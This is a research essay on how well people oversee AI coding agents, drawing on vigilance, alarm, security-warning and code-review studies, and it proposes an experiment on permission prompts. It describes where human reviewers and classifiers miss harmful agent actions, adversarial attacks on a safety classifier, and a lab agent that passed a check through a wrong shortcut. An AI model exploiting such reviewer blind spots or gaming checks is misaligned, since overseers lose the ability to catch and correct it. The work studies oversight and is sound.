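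Later files might contain fewer problems, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five short files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. They swapped the two faulty files for about half the participants. None of the participants knew in advance that there were bugs.

One bug was in a shop's discounts. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels two to four should get 10% off, but the code left out level two. The other bug was a missing "break", a one-word instruction. Without it, the program added a second shipping charge to British orders.

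| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower in the last file. The drop for the missing "break" could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 10-point rise in detection to a 28-point drop. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers can recognise a missing "break" as a familiar pattern, whereas they need to understand both the documentation and the code to find the discount bug. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish that the file's position matters more for one bug than for the other.

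Because the researchers assigned the positions at random, position probably caused the difference for the discount bug, but not necessarily through fatigue. By the last file, reviewers had been working longer, but they also had four other files to keep in mind and may have been keen to finish. They had the last file on screen for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. A rest before the last file should help if tiredness was the cause, but it might change nothing if reviewers simply gave that file less time. Reviewers may not be able to say which it was, since about three-quarters of participants did not think position had affected them.

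In real projects, the relationship between position and bugs is much weaker. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 pull requests and found that 56.7% of files in first position were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so pull request size may explain some of this small difference. The measure is also imprecise, because a later fix may concern a different fault.

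When people review agents' code, the size of a change may matter more than a file's position in it, because agents can produce a lot of code before anyone looks at it. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of a comment on any particular file by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a 20-file change are about a fifth of those in a two-file change. Rahman and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers spread their attention more thinly, though a reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting on it.

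### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers can also miss a problem while reading carefully for something else. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

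Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, one (3%) noticed the logged passwords and seven (21%) noticed MD5. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 19 (46%) noticed the logged passwords and 25 (61%) noticed MD5. Two other groups got the same instruction plus a security checklist but did not do significantly better, even when the checklist had only seven items, all relevant to the code.

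The paper describes people with security instructions as eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, the share found was 12% without instructions and 54% in the three groups with them, about four and a half times as high. The instructions may also have made people more willing to flag harmless code, so the higher share does not prove that they became better at telling safe code from unsafe code.

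Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for such a large difference between groups doing the same short task. People without instructions most often said they had missed the logged passwords because they were concentrating on something other than security. They most often blamed missing MD5 on a lack of knowledge.

In an earlier experiment, many reviewers missed a flaw even after being told there was one. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review code that failed to check what users typed in. They then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Some found it on the second attempt, but 60 (41%) never did. No group took a second look without a warning, so the experiment cannot show how much the warning itself helped.

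A reviewer who sees only "Allow this?" is in much the same position as the participants who had no security instructions. A specific question, such as whether the command sends data outside the company, might work better. But the participants in these experiments received their instructions or warning only once. If the same question appeared on every prompt, people might stop reading it, as the students installing phone apps seem to have done with permission warnings.

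### Checking a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people on code written by an agent. All participants knew at least basic Python, and each used the agent to write six short functions. Two were correct, two had faults that made an automatic check fail, and two had "silent" faults that passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

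In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges. Its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants corrected 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults that had a result. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in the other 43 cases.

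| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

Most of the people who missed a fault had therefore done some checking, but they either had no test that could expose the fault or could not interpret the result. Measuring oversight by counting tests or messages to the agent would have made many of these participants appear to be doing well.

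Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent fixing the fault, so the difference doesn't prove that reading more slowly helps people catch faults.

Detection also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, whereas a vigilance decrement would have made it fall. Between the two rounds, participants learned which of their solutions had failed, and feedback had also helped Mackworth's observers. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised more of the faults. One said that the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Four of the six tasks started with faulty code, so the experiment cannot show how well people would detect faults from an agent that is nearly always right.

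### A right answer by the wrong method

Even experts can accept bad work when they check only the result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a computational biology lab that was testing agents on routine analyses. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the two publications are not independent.

One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to average, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

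Approving a plan beforehand might not have helped. A plan to average each fly and then the group would have looked correct, because the agent made its mistake while carrying out the work. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, but reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes later.

Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher's quick check was to plot the two front legs and see whether they alternated. That would reveal some serious errors. But an agent can also shift every label by one video frame when it moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The legs would still alternate, so the plot would still look plausible.

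Reading the full record would catch more errors but take much longer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute. Few people would spend that long checking a trivia answer, and the log of a run lasting several hours could be far longer. Auditors then have to choose which parts to read, and they need to understand the work well enough to choose the right ones. The fieldwork shows how errors can get past experts but doesn't measure how often they do.

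### Four reasons for missing a problem

A reviewer may miss a problem because they did not look, did not understand what they saw, trusted the agent, or thought the stakes were too low to justify checking. These causes overlap, since trust and low stakes are both reasons to look less closely, but each needs a different remedy. Vigilance and alarm research covers some of these causes much better than others.

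Vigilance research is mostly about people who stop looking or who demand stronger evidence before they respond. Studies of habituation to security warnings are also about people who look less. Breaks, feedback and changes in a warning's appearance are meant to counter this kind of failure, and they might help a reviewer stay attentive through the last file in a long review.

They would do little for someone who reads a command closely and doesn't see why it is dangerous. In signal detection theory, this reviewer has low sensitivity. Vigilance researchers usually choose signals that a fresh observer can recognise, so their experiments provide little evidence about how to raise sensitivity that was low from the start. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python corrected 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39%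 and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Alarm research is relevant to how people trust tests. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley distinguished between acting on an alarm and relying on its silence, and a passed test is rather like an alarm that stays silent. One participant in the coding experiment ran the available checks and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers made the same assumption about code that passed its tests. Unlike a hospital monitor, an agent can write both the code and the tests, so a wrong reading of the task may lead to the same mistake in both.

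The closest parallel to judging the stakes is how nurses triage alarms, letting less serious ones wait. Similarly, a participant in the coding experiment said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve much effort. But nurses could often tell which alarms were serious, whereas a reviewer who has not understood an agent's change may not know what is at stake.

### Checking less: decay or good sense

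Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking a system's work at first, then deciding "I can offload this" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Mitchell and colleagues would see this as the start of a decline in oversight. It could also be a sensible way to save time.

A simple calculation shows when checking less makes sense. Let p be the chance that a piece of work contains a serious mistake, h the chance that a check will catch it, L the loss that catching it would prevent and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

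p × h × L > k

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches 40% of mistakes, about the rate at which participants corrected silent faults in the coding experiment. If a mistake would waste five hours, checking is worthwhile only when more than one in 12 pieces of work contains a mistake. Checking therefore stops being worthwhile if the agent improves from one mistake in five pieces of work to one in 20. But if a mistake would waste 50 hours, the threshold is one in 120, so checking the improved agent is still worthwhile.

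A fall in checking therefore doesn't by itself show that oversight has decayed. If people are allocating their effort sensibly, they should check less only as the agent becomes more reliable, keep checking work where mistakes would be serious, and check more when the agent starts on something unfamiliar. If their oversight is decaying, they should check less even when the agent is no more reliable than before, including on work where mistakes would be serious. If tiredness is part of the cause, checking should also recover after a rest.

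Some of the interviews support the first account. People said they checked more when a task was important and less when they were in a hurry. Some were aware of this as they did it, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. But these are reports of what people believe they do, and another interviewee admitted that, when busy, they might not notice they had stopped paying attention.

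The coding experiment suggests that people may choose how much to check but base the choice on a poor estimate of the risk. Participants rated their own thoroughness lower when they missed a silent fault (3.5 out of 5) than when they caught one (4.1), so they seem to have had some idea when they had checked less. Yet in 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They seem to have underestimated the chance that the work was wrong, which is p in the calculation.

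How people respond to a visible failure could also help separate the two accounts, because a failure is a good reason to think the agent less reliable. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues tentatively suggest that the extra care wore off quickly. But if that were all that happened, detection should have returned to about 40%, the rate for silent faults that came before the visible failure in the same round, not dropped to 9%. Only six people contributed to the 9% figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so chance or harder tasks may explain much of the drop.

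Both accounts could also be true over a longer period. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who delegate work lose the skills they need to check it, and one interviewee felt that their coding was "getting rusty". In the calculation, lost skill means a lower h. If h fell from 40% to 20%, a ten-minute check against a five-hour mistake would be worthwhile only when more than one piece of work in six was faulty. People would then have a reason to check even less and might lose more skill, even if each decision to skip a check was sensible. The coding experiment found no sign that people who used agents more were worse at catching faults, but with 36 participants it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

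## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Reviewers missed things in every case so far, but the cases differ in almost everything else. In the table, the pace column includes the time per item where known, and the last three columns give the effects of longer work, rarer targets and higher volume. "Unknown" means none of the studies discussed so far settles the question.

| Case | Pace | Material | Prevalence | Feedback | Cost of a wrong flag | Adversary | More time | Rarer targets | Higher volume |
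|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock-watching and similar tests | Fixed, often fast | Simple signals | 2–36% in one experiment | Usually none | None | None | Fewer hits, mostly within half an hour | Stricter criterion | Sensitivity falls more often at fast rates |
| Breast screening | Reader's choice, median 36 seconds | Complex images | About 1% | Delayed | Needless hospital tests | None | Fewer recalls, hits steady or slightly lower | Unknown | Unknown |
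| Airport baggage | Screener's choice, with a queue waiting | Complex images | 1–4% with planted threats | Immediate for planted threats | A hand search | Imitated in covert tests | Hits steady except at high load | More misses, fewer false alarms | Hits fall over a session |
| Bedside alarms | The monitor's | Brief signal about a known patient | 0.4–13% need action | On reaching the patient | Time away from other patients | None | Slower responses during a shift | Unknown | Slower in one study, no link in a larger one |
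| Drug alerts and reminders | Clinician's choice after an interruption | Short message about the clinician's own patient | 7% relevant in one hospital | Unknown | Needless change of treatment | None | Mixed over months | Unknown | Lower acceptance of reminders |
| Browser and app warnings | User's choice | Short warning, often hard to judge | 37% risky in the app experiment | None in the app experiment | Loss of a site or app | Possible | Rejection of risky apps fell from 87% to 55% in three weeks | Unknown | Unknown apart from repetition |
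| Phishing email | Reader's choice | Messages that look ordinary | 1–20% in one experiment | After clicking a test email | A lost or delayed message | Imitated by testers | Unknown | More attacks succeed | Unknown |
| Claude Code prompts | User's choice, agent waits | Commands, some with hidden effects | Unknown | Unknown | Usually a short delay | None in the test | 17% of dangerous commands caught early, 5% after 50 prompts | Unknown | Unknown apart from the number of prompts |
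| Code review | Reviewer's choice | Code that takes effort to understand | Unknown in real projects | Between rounds in one experiment | Extra work for the author | None | One of two bugs missed more often in the last file | Unknown | Fewer comments per file |

The nine cases differ in several ways at once, so nobody can tell from them which feature protects people's performance. Mammogram readers and baggage screeners held up well over time, and both largely control their own pace. The students choosing phone apps also largely controlled their pace, but they lost more than a third of their hits in three weeks. Unlike the students, the mammogram readers and screeners were trained professionals who received some feedback.

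### Loss of sensitivity over time

Losing sensitivity would be the most damaging kind of decline, because telling a reviewer to flag more readily cannot restore the ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. There is little evidence of this decline outside the laboratory. Among mammogram readers in England, sensitivity (d′) barely changed during a session. Norwegian readers found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on, but their false alarms also fell, which is consistent with a stricter criterion for flagging. In the hour-long baggage simulation, Buser reports that sensitivity (dₐ) rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners needed to warm up. Buser also describes a four-hour simulation by Ghylin and colleagues in which airport screeners' hits, false alarms and response times all fell between the first hour and the fourth, but their sensitivity showed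 no detectable change.

The field evidence conflicts even for radar operators, whose work prompted Mackworth's research. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a brief wartime report in which operators' detections dropped after 30 minutes of looking for submarines and after 45 minutes of looking for aircraft. Another study mixed simulated data into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators.

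If trained people doing similar work do not reliably lose sensitivity, there is little reason to expect people approving an agent's commands to lose it. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted, so the later ones were probably no harder to recognise. But without the testers' false alarm rate, we can't conclude that any of them lost sensitivity.

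On present evidence, neither the direction nor the size of this finding transfers to permission prompts. The proposed cause could still apply to someone watching a fast live run, who has to remember what the agent is allowed to do while events go by. Parasuraman blamed this combination of speed and memory load for lost sensitivity.

### A stricter criterion when harm is rare

The evidence on rarity is more consistent. When targets were rare, people missed more of them or became less willing to report them, whether they were looking for tools in cluttered pictures, weapons in X-rays or attacks in email. The effect also reverses when targets are common. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target, and people raised more false alarms than usual. Prevalence probably affects people who review AI agents in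 the same direction, although nobody has tested this by varying how often problems appear.

Misses rose by 23 percentage points in one of Wolfe's experiments and by 26 in another, but the size of this effect does not transfer to overseeing agents. The rare targets in those experiments still appeared in 1% or 2% of displays. Harmful agent actions may be much rarer than that, and each kind of harm is rarer still. Mitroff, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, points out that about one mammogram in 100 shows cancer, but a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Likewise, a reviewer who sees one harmful action in 1,000 might see an attempt to delete backups only once in 10,000 actions.

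The cause of the effect is also uncertain. In several experiments, observers became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback. The newly trained American screeners caught more threats when threats were common, but they also received feedback in that part of the test and not in the earlier parts, where threats were rare. People who approve an agent's actions seldom learn whether they were right, so if the effect depends on feedback, it may be weaker for them than for the volunteers in these experiments.

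In the 98% experiment, almost every bag contained a target, but people did not report targets any faster. This is evidence against the explanation that people get into the habit of giving the usual answer quickly. A designer worried about the rarity of harmful actions therefore has more reason to change how often reviewers see them than to slow down the "approve" button.

### Weaker responses to repeated prompts

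Of the four findings, this one comes from tasks most like approving an agent's actions. The students installing apps and Anthropic's testers both caught less as they saw more prompts, so people who see many similar permission prompts will probably respond to them less carefully.

The size of the decline differs nearly twofold between the two closest studies available. Students who always saw the same design lost about 37% of their initial hits after some 71 warnings in three weeks, while Anthropic's testers caught about 70% less after 50 prompts in a single session.

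The starting points differ even more, at 87% for the students and about 17% for the testers. Much of the students' decline came from seeing the same design repeatedly. Varying the design might also help people reviewing an agent, but it could not help them catch the dangerous commands they were missing from the start.

Repeated alerts do not always make people less responsive. In the New York clinics, responses to most of the new reminders did not steadily decline, and in the larger study of hospital alarms, nurses who had heard more needless alarms were no slower to respond. Nurses can often tell from a patient's history whether an alarm is likely to matter. The finding that repetition reduces responsiveness should therefore apply best to prompts that look alike and give the reviewer little basis for telling which ones matter.

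### Worse performance under high volume

Volume is images per minute for a baggage screener, patients or alarms for a nurse, and files per change for a code reviewer. As volume rose, review usually got worse, slower or less thorough. In the larger alarm study, nurses responded more slowly when they had two or more patients, but not when there were more alarms. In the Swedish emergency departments, more alarms mostly delayed responses to minor ones. Higher volume probably also worsens oversight of agents, but does less harm where people can see which requests are serious.

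We cannot use the airport figures to estimate the size of any decline among developers overseeing AI agents, because developers usually make decisions much less often than busy screeners. Meuter and Lacherez found a decline in threat detection when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute. According to Anthropic, permission prompts ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Even 200 prompts in an eight-hour day would average one every 2.4 minutes, about a thirteenth of the screeners' rate. The rate could be higher at times if an agent sends a burst of requests or a developer runs several agents at once.

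Buser reports that differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in hits in the airport field study, while time on the task, load and the other measured conditions together explained 1.8%. Choosing or training reviewers well might therefore matter more than limiting their workload.

The causes of lapses probably differ too. An airport screener who takes longer holds up passengers, and a nurse can't respond to alarms in two rooms at once. When an agent waits for approval, unanswered prompts cause only delay, so a high volume of prompts should do harm mainly when people rush to clear the backlog.

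### When a number can be carried over

Designers who know only the direction of an effect can still use it, for example to make prompts less repetitive, but they need its size to decide how many prompts are too many. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain when a result measured in one population can be used to calculate the result in another. They complain that researchers usually list the threats to such a transfer and seldom state the conditions that would make it work.

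In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be misleading there. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the products:

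P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and "do" means the experimenters impose the treatment. The sum runs over all age groups.

For baggage screening, let x be 30 minutes of work, y a caught threat and z the load. Meuter and Lacherez measured a hit rate of 87% after 30 minutes at high load. They found no decline at low load, so assume that the rate there was 94%, the level at which the high-load sessions began. An airport with high load 80% of the time would then expect

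0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × 94% = 88.4%

and one with high load 10% of the time would expect

0.1 × 87% + 0.9 × 94% = 93.3%

Meuter and Lacherez classed half of their sessions as high load, so an airport that used their average would expect about 90.5%. That is too high for the busy airport and too low for the quiet one.

The weights in this calculation should be the share of threats that arrive at high load, not the share of time spent there. If bags come through twice as fast at high load and threats are spread evenly among them, the quiet airport would receive 18% of its threats at high load, and its expected hit rate would fall to 92.7%. If smugglers always waited for high load, the expected hit rate would be 87%, however quiet the airport was for the rest of the day.

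The hit rates need even more care, because the formula assumes they are the same in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this assumption can fail with an example that uses language skill in place of age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment. It only indicates their age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the same skill at a different age than people in the other city, people with equal skill in the two cities will respond differently, and reweighting by skill will give the wrong answer.

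Images per minute could mislead in the same way. A high rate may mean a long queue at one airport and experienced screeners who work quickly at another. The 87% would apply to the first airport but perhaps not to the second. Screeners also speed up as a session goes on, so their pace depends partly on how long they have worked. The right weight is then how often screeners work at a high rate after 30 minutes, rather than over the whole day.

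No amount of data on hit rates and loads can show which of these situations an airport is in. Pearl and Bareinboim argue that this takes knowledge of what causes the differences between the two places. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues make a similar judgement informally when they say that their results are most likely to hold for other self-paced work in radiology and pathology, and warn against assuming that they apply to vigilance tasks in general.

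### Why reweighting stops short of agents

Applying the formula to agent review would require a hit rate for each kind of situation that reviewers face. The situations would need to be sorted at least by whether the reviewer fully understands the material and whether an adversary adapts to what the reviewer does.

Mammogram readers understand their material and have no adversary. Covert testers at airports and the senders of fake phishing emails imitate an adversary, but they follow a plan, and the people they test are checking familiar things such as bags and emails. Code reviewers and Anthropic's testers may have only partly understood their material, but nobody was adapting to them. None of these studies measured how often reviewers catch an adversary who learns from failed attempts and works through material they only partly understand, so the formula has no hit rate to multiply by its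 weight for that situation.

Anthropic has run a test of this kind on its classifier. The safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into records of real coding work, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the ones that succeeded, and Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the attacks a person would have caught.

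Estimating the missing hit rate from the neighbouring cases, by taking the rate for code review and subtracting something for the adversary, could give a figure that is much too high. This method assumes that an adversary does equally well whether or not the reviewer understands the material, but an adversary has most to gain where the reviewer understands little.

Without the missing rate, a designer can only put limits on the overall hit rate. Suppose that reviewers catch 60% of an agent's ordinary mistakes and that 10% of harmful actions come from an adaptive attacker. The overall hit rate is then between 54%, if reviewers catch none of the attacks, and 64%, if they catch all of them, which is a range a designer could work with. The range widens to 30% to 80% if attackers cause half of the harmful actions, and to 0% to 100% if they cause all of them. Reweighting may therefore become useful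 for agents that mostly make ordinary mistakes, once someone has measured how often people catch those mistakes in real work.

### Which research fits which kind of oversight

Watching a live run is the form of oversight most like a vigilance task. The clock-watching experiments are a reasonable guide to whether detection gets better or worse during a watch, and Carnegie Mellon University's surveillance experiment is a guide to the effect of rare threats. Since detection got worse in the clock-watching experiments, a designer who relies on this kind of oversight has good reason to keep watches short. It would be risky to assume more than this, because the students supervising drones became less willing to accept the software's recommendations over time.

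When software flags an action and calls someone to look at it, the task is more like responding to a bedside alarm. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included an action that the classifier blocked, according to Anthropic. A single programmer would hardly notice the blocks at that rate, but someone responsible for 500 sessions a day would have at least 50 to consider if the agents did not resolve them alone, and would need to triage them as nurses do with alarms.

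Ordinary permission prompts fall between the two, and drug alerts and app permissions are better guides to them than either clocks or monitors.

Reviewing a plan is more like reading a colleague's code than keeping watch or responding to alarms, because the reviewer has to notice what the plan leaves out and foresee what it will lead to. The reviewer reads one long document instead of monitoring a stream of events, and often finds something to change, so neither fading attention nor the rarity of rejections is likely to be the main problem. Dangerous plans may still be rare among the rejected ones, and a reviewer who is checking whether the agent understood the task can overlook a security risk, as nearly all the code reviewers without security instructions overlooked the logged passwords.

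Different lines of research apply to different kinds of audit. An auditor who checks hundreds of short, similar actions is much like a mammogram reader and may be able to keep going for an hour or two. An auditor who has to approve one very large change faces the same problem as a code reviewer, and would probably benefit more from a smaller change than from a rest.

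## Studies that would settle the question

Records of ordinary work rarely show why reviewers miss things. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and their comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

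Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results best. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers also comment less on code with fewer faults. The agents received updates during the study, and nobody measured whether their code improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that if it did, approving more of it was reasonable.

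Researchers need items whose right answers they already know to find out whether reviewers are getting worse. To find out why, they also need to change the reviewers' conditions in ways that would help if one explanation were true but not if another were.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

Vigilance researchers have not agreed on a cause in more than 75 years. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still call it a central question. For people reviewing agents, there are at least five explanations to test:

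- **Lost sensitivity:** tired reviewers can no longer tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as they could.
- **Criterion shift:** reviewers learn that harmful actions are rare and demand more evidence before rejecting one.
- **Habituation:** reviewers look less closely at prompts because they have seen so many like them.
- **Overload:** reviewers have more requests than they have time to examine.
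- **Saving effort:** reviewers decide that close checking is not worth the trouble.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Explanation | Add breaks | Raise prevalence | Vary the prompt's appearance | Cut volume | Raise the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sensitivity | d′ recovers | d′ unchanged | Little change | d′ holds up better | More rejections, d′ unchanged |
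| Criterion shift | Little change | More hits and false alarms | Little change | Little change if prevalence stays the same | More hits and false alarms |
| Habituation | Partial recovery | Little change | Longer reading, more hits | Slower decline per day, same decline per prompt | Little change |
| Overload | Little change if the backlog remains | Little change | Little change | More hits, especially at busy times | More time for serious-looking requests, less for others |
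| Saving effort | Some recovery if tiredness had made checking harder | More checking once reviewers notice | Little change | More time per prompt | More time per prompt, more hits |

"Overload" here means too many requests. *Brain Connectivity Analysis Under Semantic Vigilance and Enhanced Mental States* uses the word for the theory that watching drains a limited mental resource. That theory belongs with lost sensitivity in the table.

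The predictions about prevalence have the strongest support. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. There is also some evidence about stakes. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect.

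More than one explanation may be true. Hemmerich and colleagues describe research in which low motivation led people to adopt a stricter criterion, so saving effort could cause the criterion to shift. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' oversight varied with risk, trust and time pressure, which would often change together in real work.

No single experimental change separates all five explanations, but some pairs are easy to tell apart. Varying the prompt's appearance should help habituated reviewers much more than overloaded ones. Raising the stakes should help reviewers who were saving effort, but do little for those who had stopped noticing the prompts.

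The effect of cutting volume is harder to interpret because doing so often changes prevalence too. When Yan had a model approve some harmless actions automatically, participants made fewer decisions, but the share of unwanted actions among those they reviewed rose from 39% to 70%. Any improvement could have come from either change. To test volume alone, researchers would have to remove the same fraction of harmful and harmless prompts.

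### A factorial experiment with developers

A factorial experiment would test all eight combinations of two levels each of pacing, prevalence and richness. Researchers would randomly assign professional developers to these combinations, and each developer would answer 200 permission prompts from a coding agent.

To test pacing, one group of developers would get each new prompt only after answering the last one, while another group would get prompts on a schedule copied from a self-paced developer. Both groups would see prompts at the same average rate, so a difference between them would come from control over timing rather than speed. Speed needs its own experiment, because Klein and Feltmate describe a proposal that people lose sensitivity when events come quickly and become stricter when they come slowly.

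**Prevalence.** Either 2% or 20% of the prompts in a session would be harmful (four or 40 prompts). Every developer would see four harmful test commands drawn from the same pool, two in each half of the session. The other 36 harmful prompts in the 20% condition would serve only to make harm more common, and researchers would leave them out of the main comparison.

Even 2% is probably much higher than the share of harmful actions in real work, but rarer events take a long time to study. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action when they reviewed all of them. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a developer working at that speed would need more than two hours, on average, to see one.

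The experiment would vary how much information developers see. Half would see only the command, while the others would also see its effects, such as which files it would delete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* criticises current prompts for leaving out these effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the signs of a problem are available to a reviewer from whether the reviewer can detect them. Experts with plenty of time should therefore check beforehand that they can tell from the command alone that each harmful command is harmful. Otherwise the experiment would count errors caused by missing information as inattention.

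Researchers should randomise where the harmful commands appear and use each command equally often in both halves of the session. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants corrected between 8% and 75% of silent faults, depending on the task. If hit rates for different commands have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and researchers use six commands early in the session and six others late, the choice of commands alone would typically produce a difference of about 12 points between the halves, however many developers took part. That is as large as the whole decline among Anthropic's testers.

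Every developer should also receive the same number of prompts, so that the late results do not come only from people who worked quickly. People who leave early can still affect the late results. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, both missing results came from the sixth and last task.

Developers should not learn during the session whether their answers were right, because people who oversee agents seldom do. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every answer made the shift towards a stricter criterion almost one standard deviation larger. An experiment with such feedback could exaggerate the effect of rarity.

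### Measuring more than hits

Researchers would measure the false alarm rate on the 160 or more harmless prompts in each session. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) suggests changing instructions, rewards or prevalence to keep this rate high enough to distinguish a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity. Researchers could also include harmless commands that look alarming, such as one that deletes temporary files the agent has just created.

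Each developer would see only four harmful test commands, too few to calculate a reliable d′ for one person. Researchers could instead fit one model to everyone's answers:

z(probability of rejection) = −c + d′(h − ½) + u + v

Here h is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The term u accounts for some developers rejecting prompts more readily than others, and v accounts for some prompts looking more alarming than others. Without u and v, the formula gives the same d′ and c as the usual equations. Letting d′ and c vary with a prompt's position in the session shows which of them changes as the session goes on.

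This model would still not identify developers who stopped reading. Researchers should therefore include both blatant and subtle harmful commands, much as some vigilance studies varied the strength of the signal, and check whether developers miss the blatant ones too. They could also check by ending with a surprise question about what the last command would have done.

Reading time is probably more useful than data from wearable sensors. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they corrected a silent fault, compared with 43% on tasks where they did not. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the two kinds of task.

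### How many developers it would take

Suppose two groups of reviewers each see one harmful command per person, and their true hit rates are p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test, each group needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two hit rates. For a fall from 17% to 5%, the size that Anthropic reported, this gives

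n = [1.96 × 0.442 + 0.84 × 0.434]² / 0.12² ≈ 106

Detecting a fall from 17% to 14% takes about 2,280 reviewers per group, more than 20 times as many as detecting a fall four times as large.

Showing each reviewer several harmful commands reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion. Someone who misses one is more likely to miss another, so their answers provide less information than the same number of answers from different people. If each reviewer sees m harmful commands and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the total number of answers must increase by a factor of

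1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each reviewer judges four commands and the correlation between the same reviewer's answers is 0.2, the number of answers needed is multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Comparing 17% with 5% then requires about 170 answers per group instead of 106, but only 43 reviewers per group.

| Hit rates to distinguish | Reviewers per group, 1 command each | 4 commands each | 20 commands each |
|---|---|---|---|
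| 17% and 5% | 106 | 43 | 26 |
| 17% and 10% | 373 | 150 | 90 |
| 17% and 14% | about 2,280 | about 910 | about 550 |

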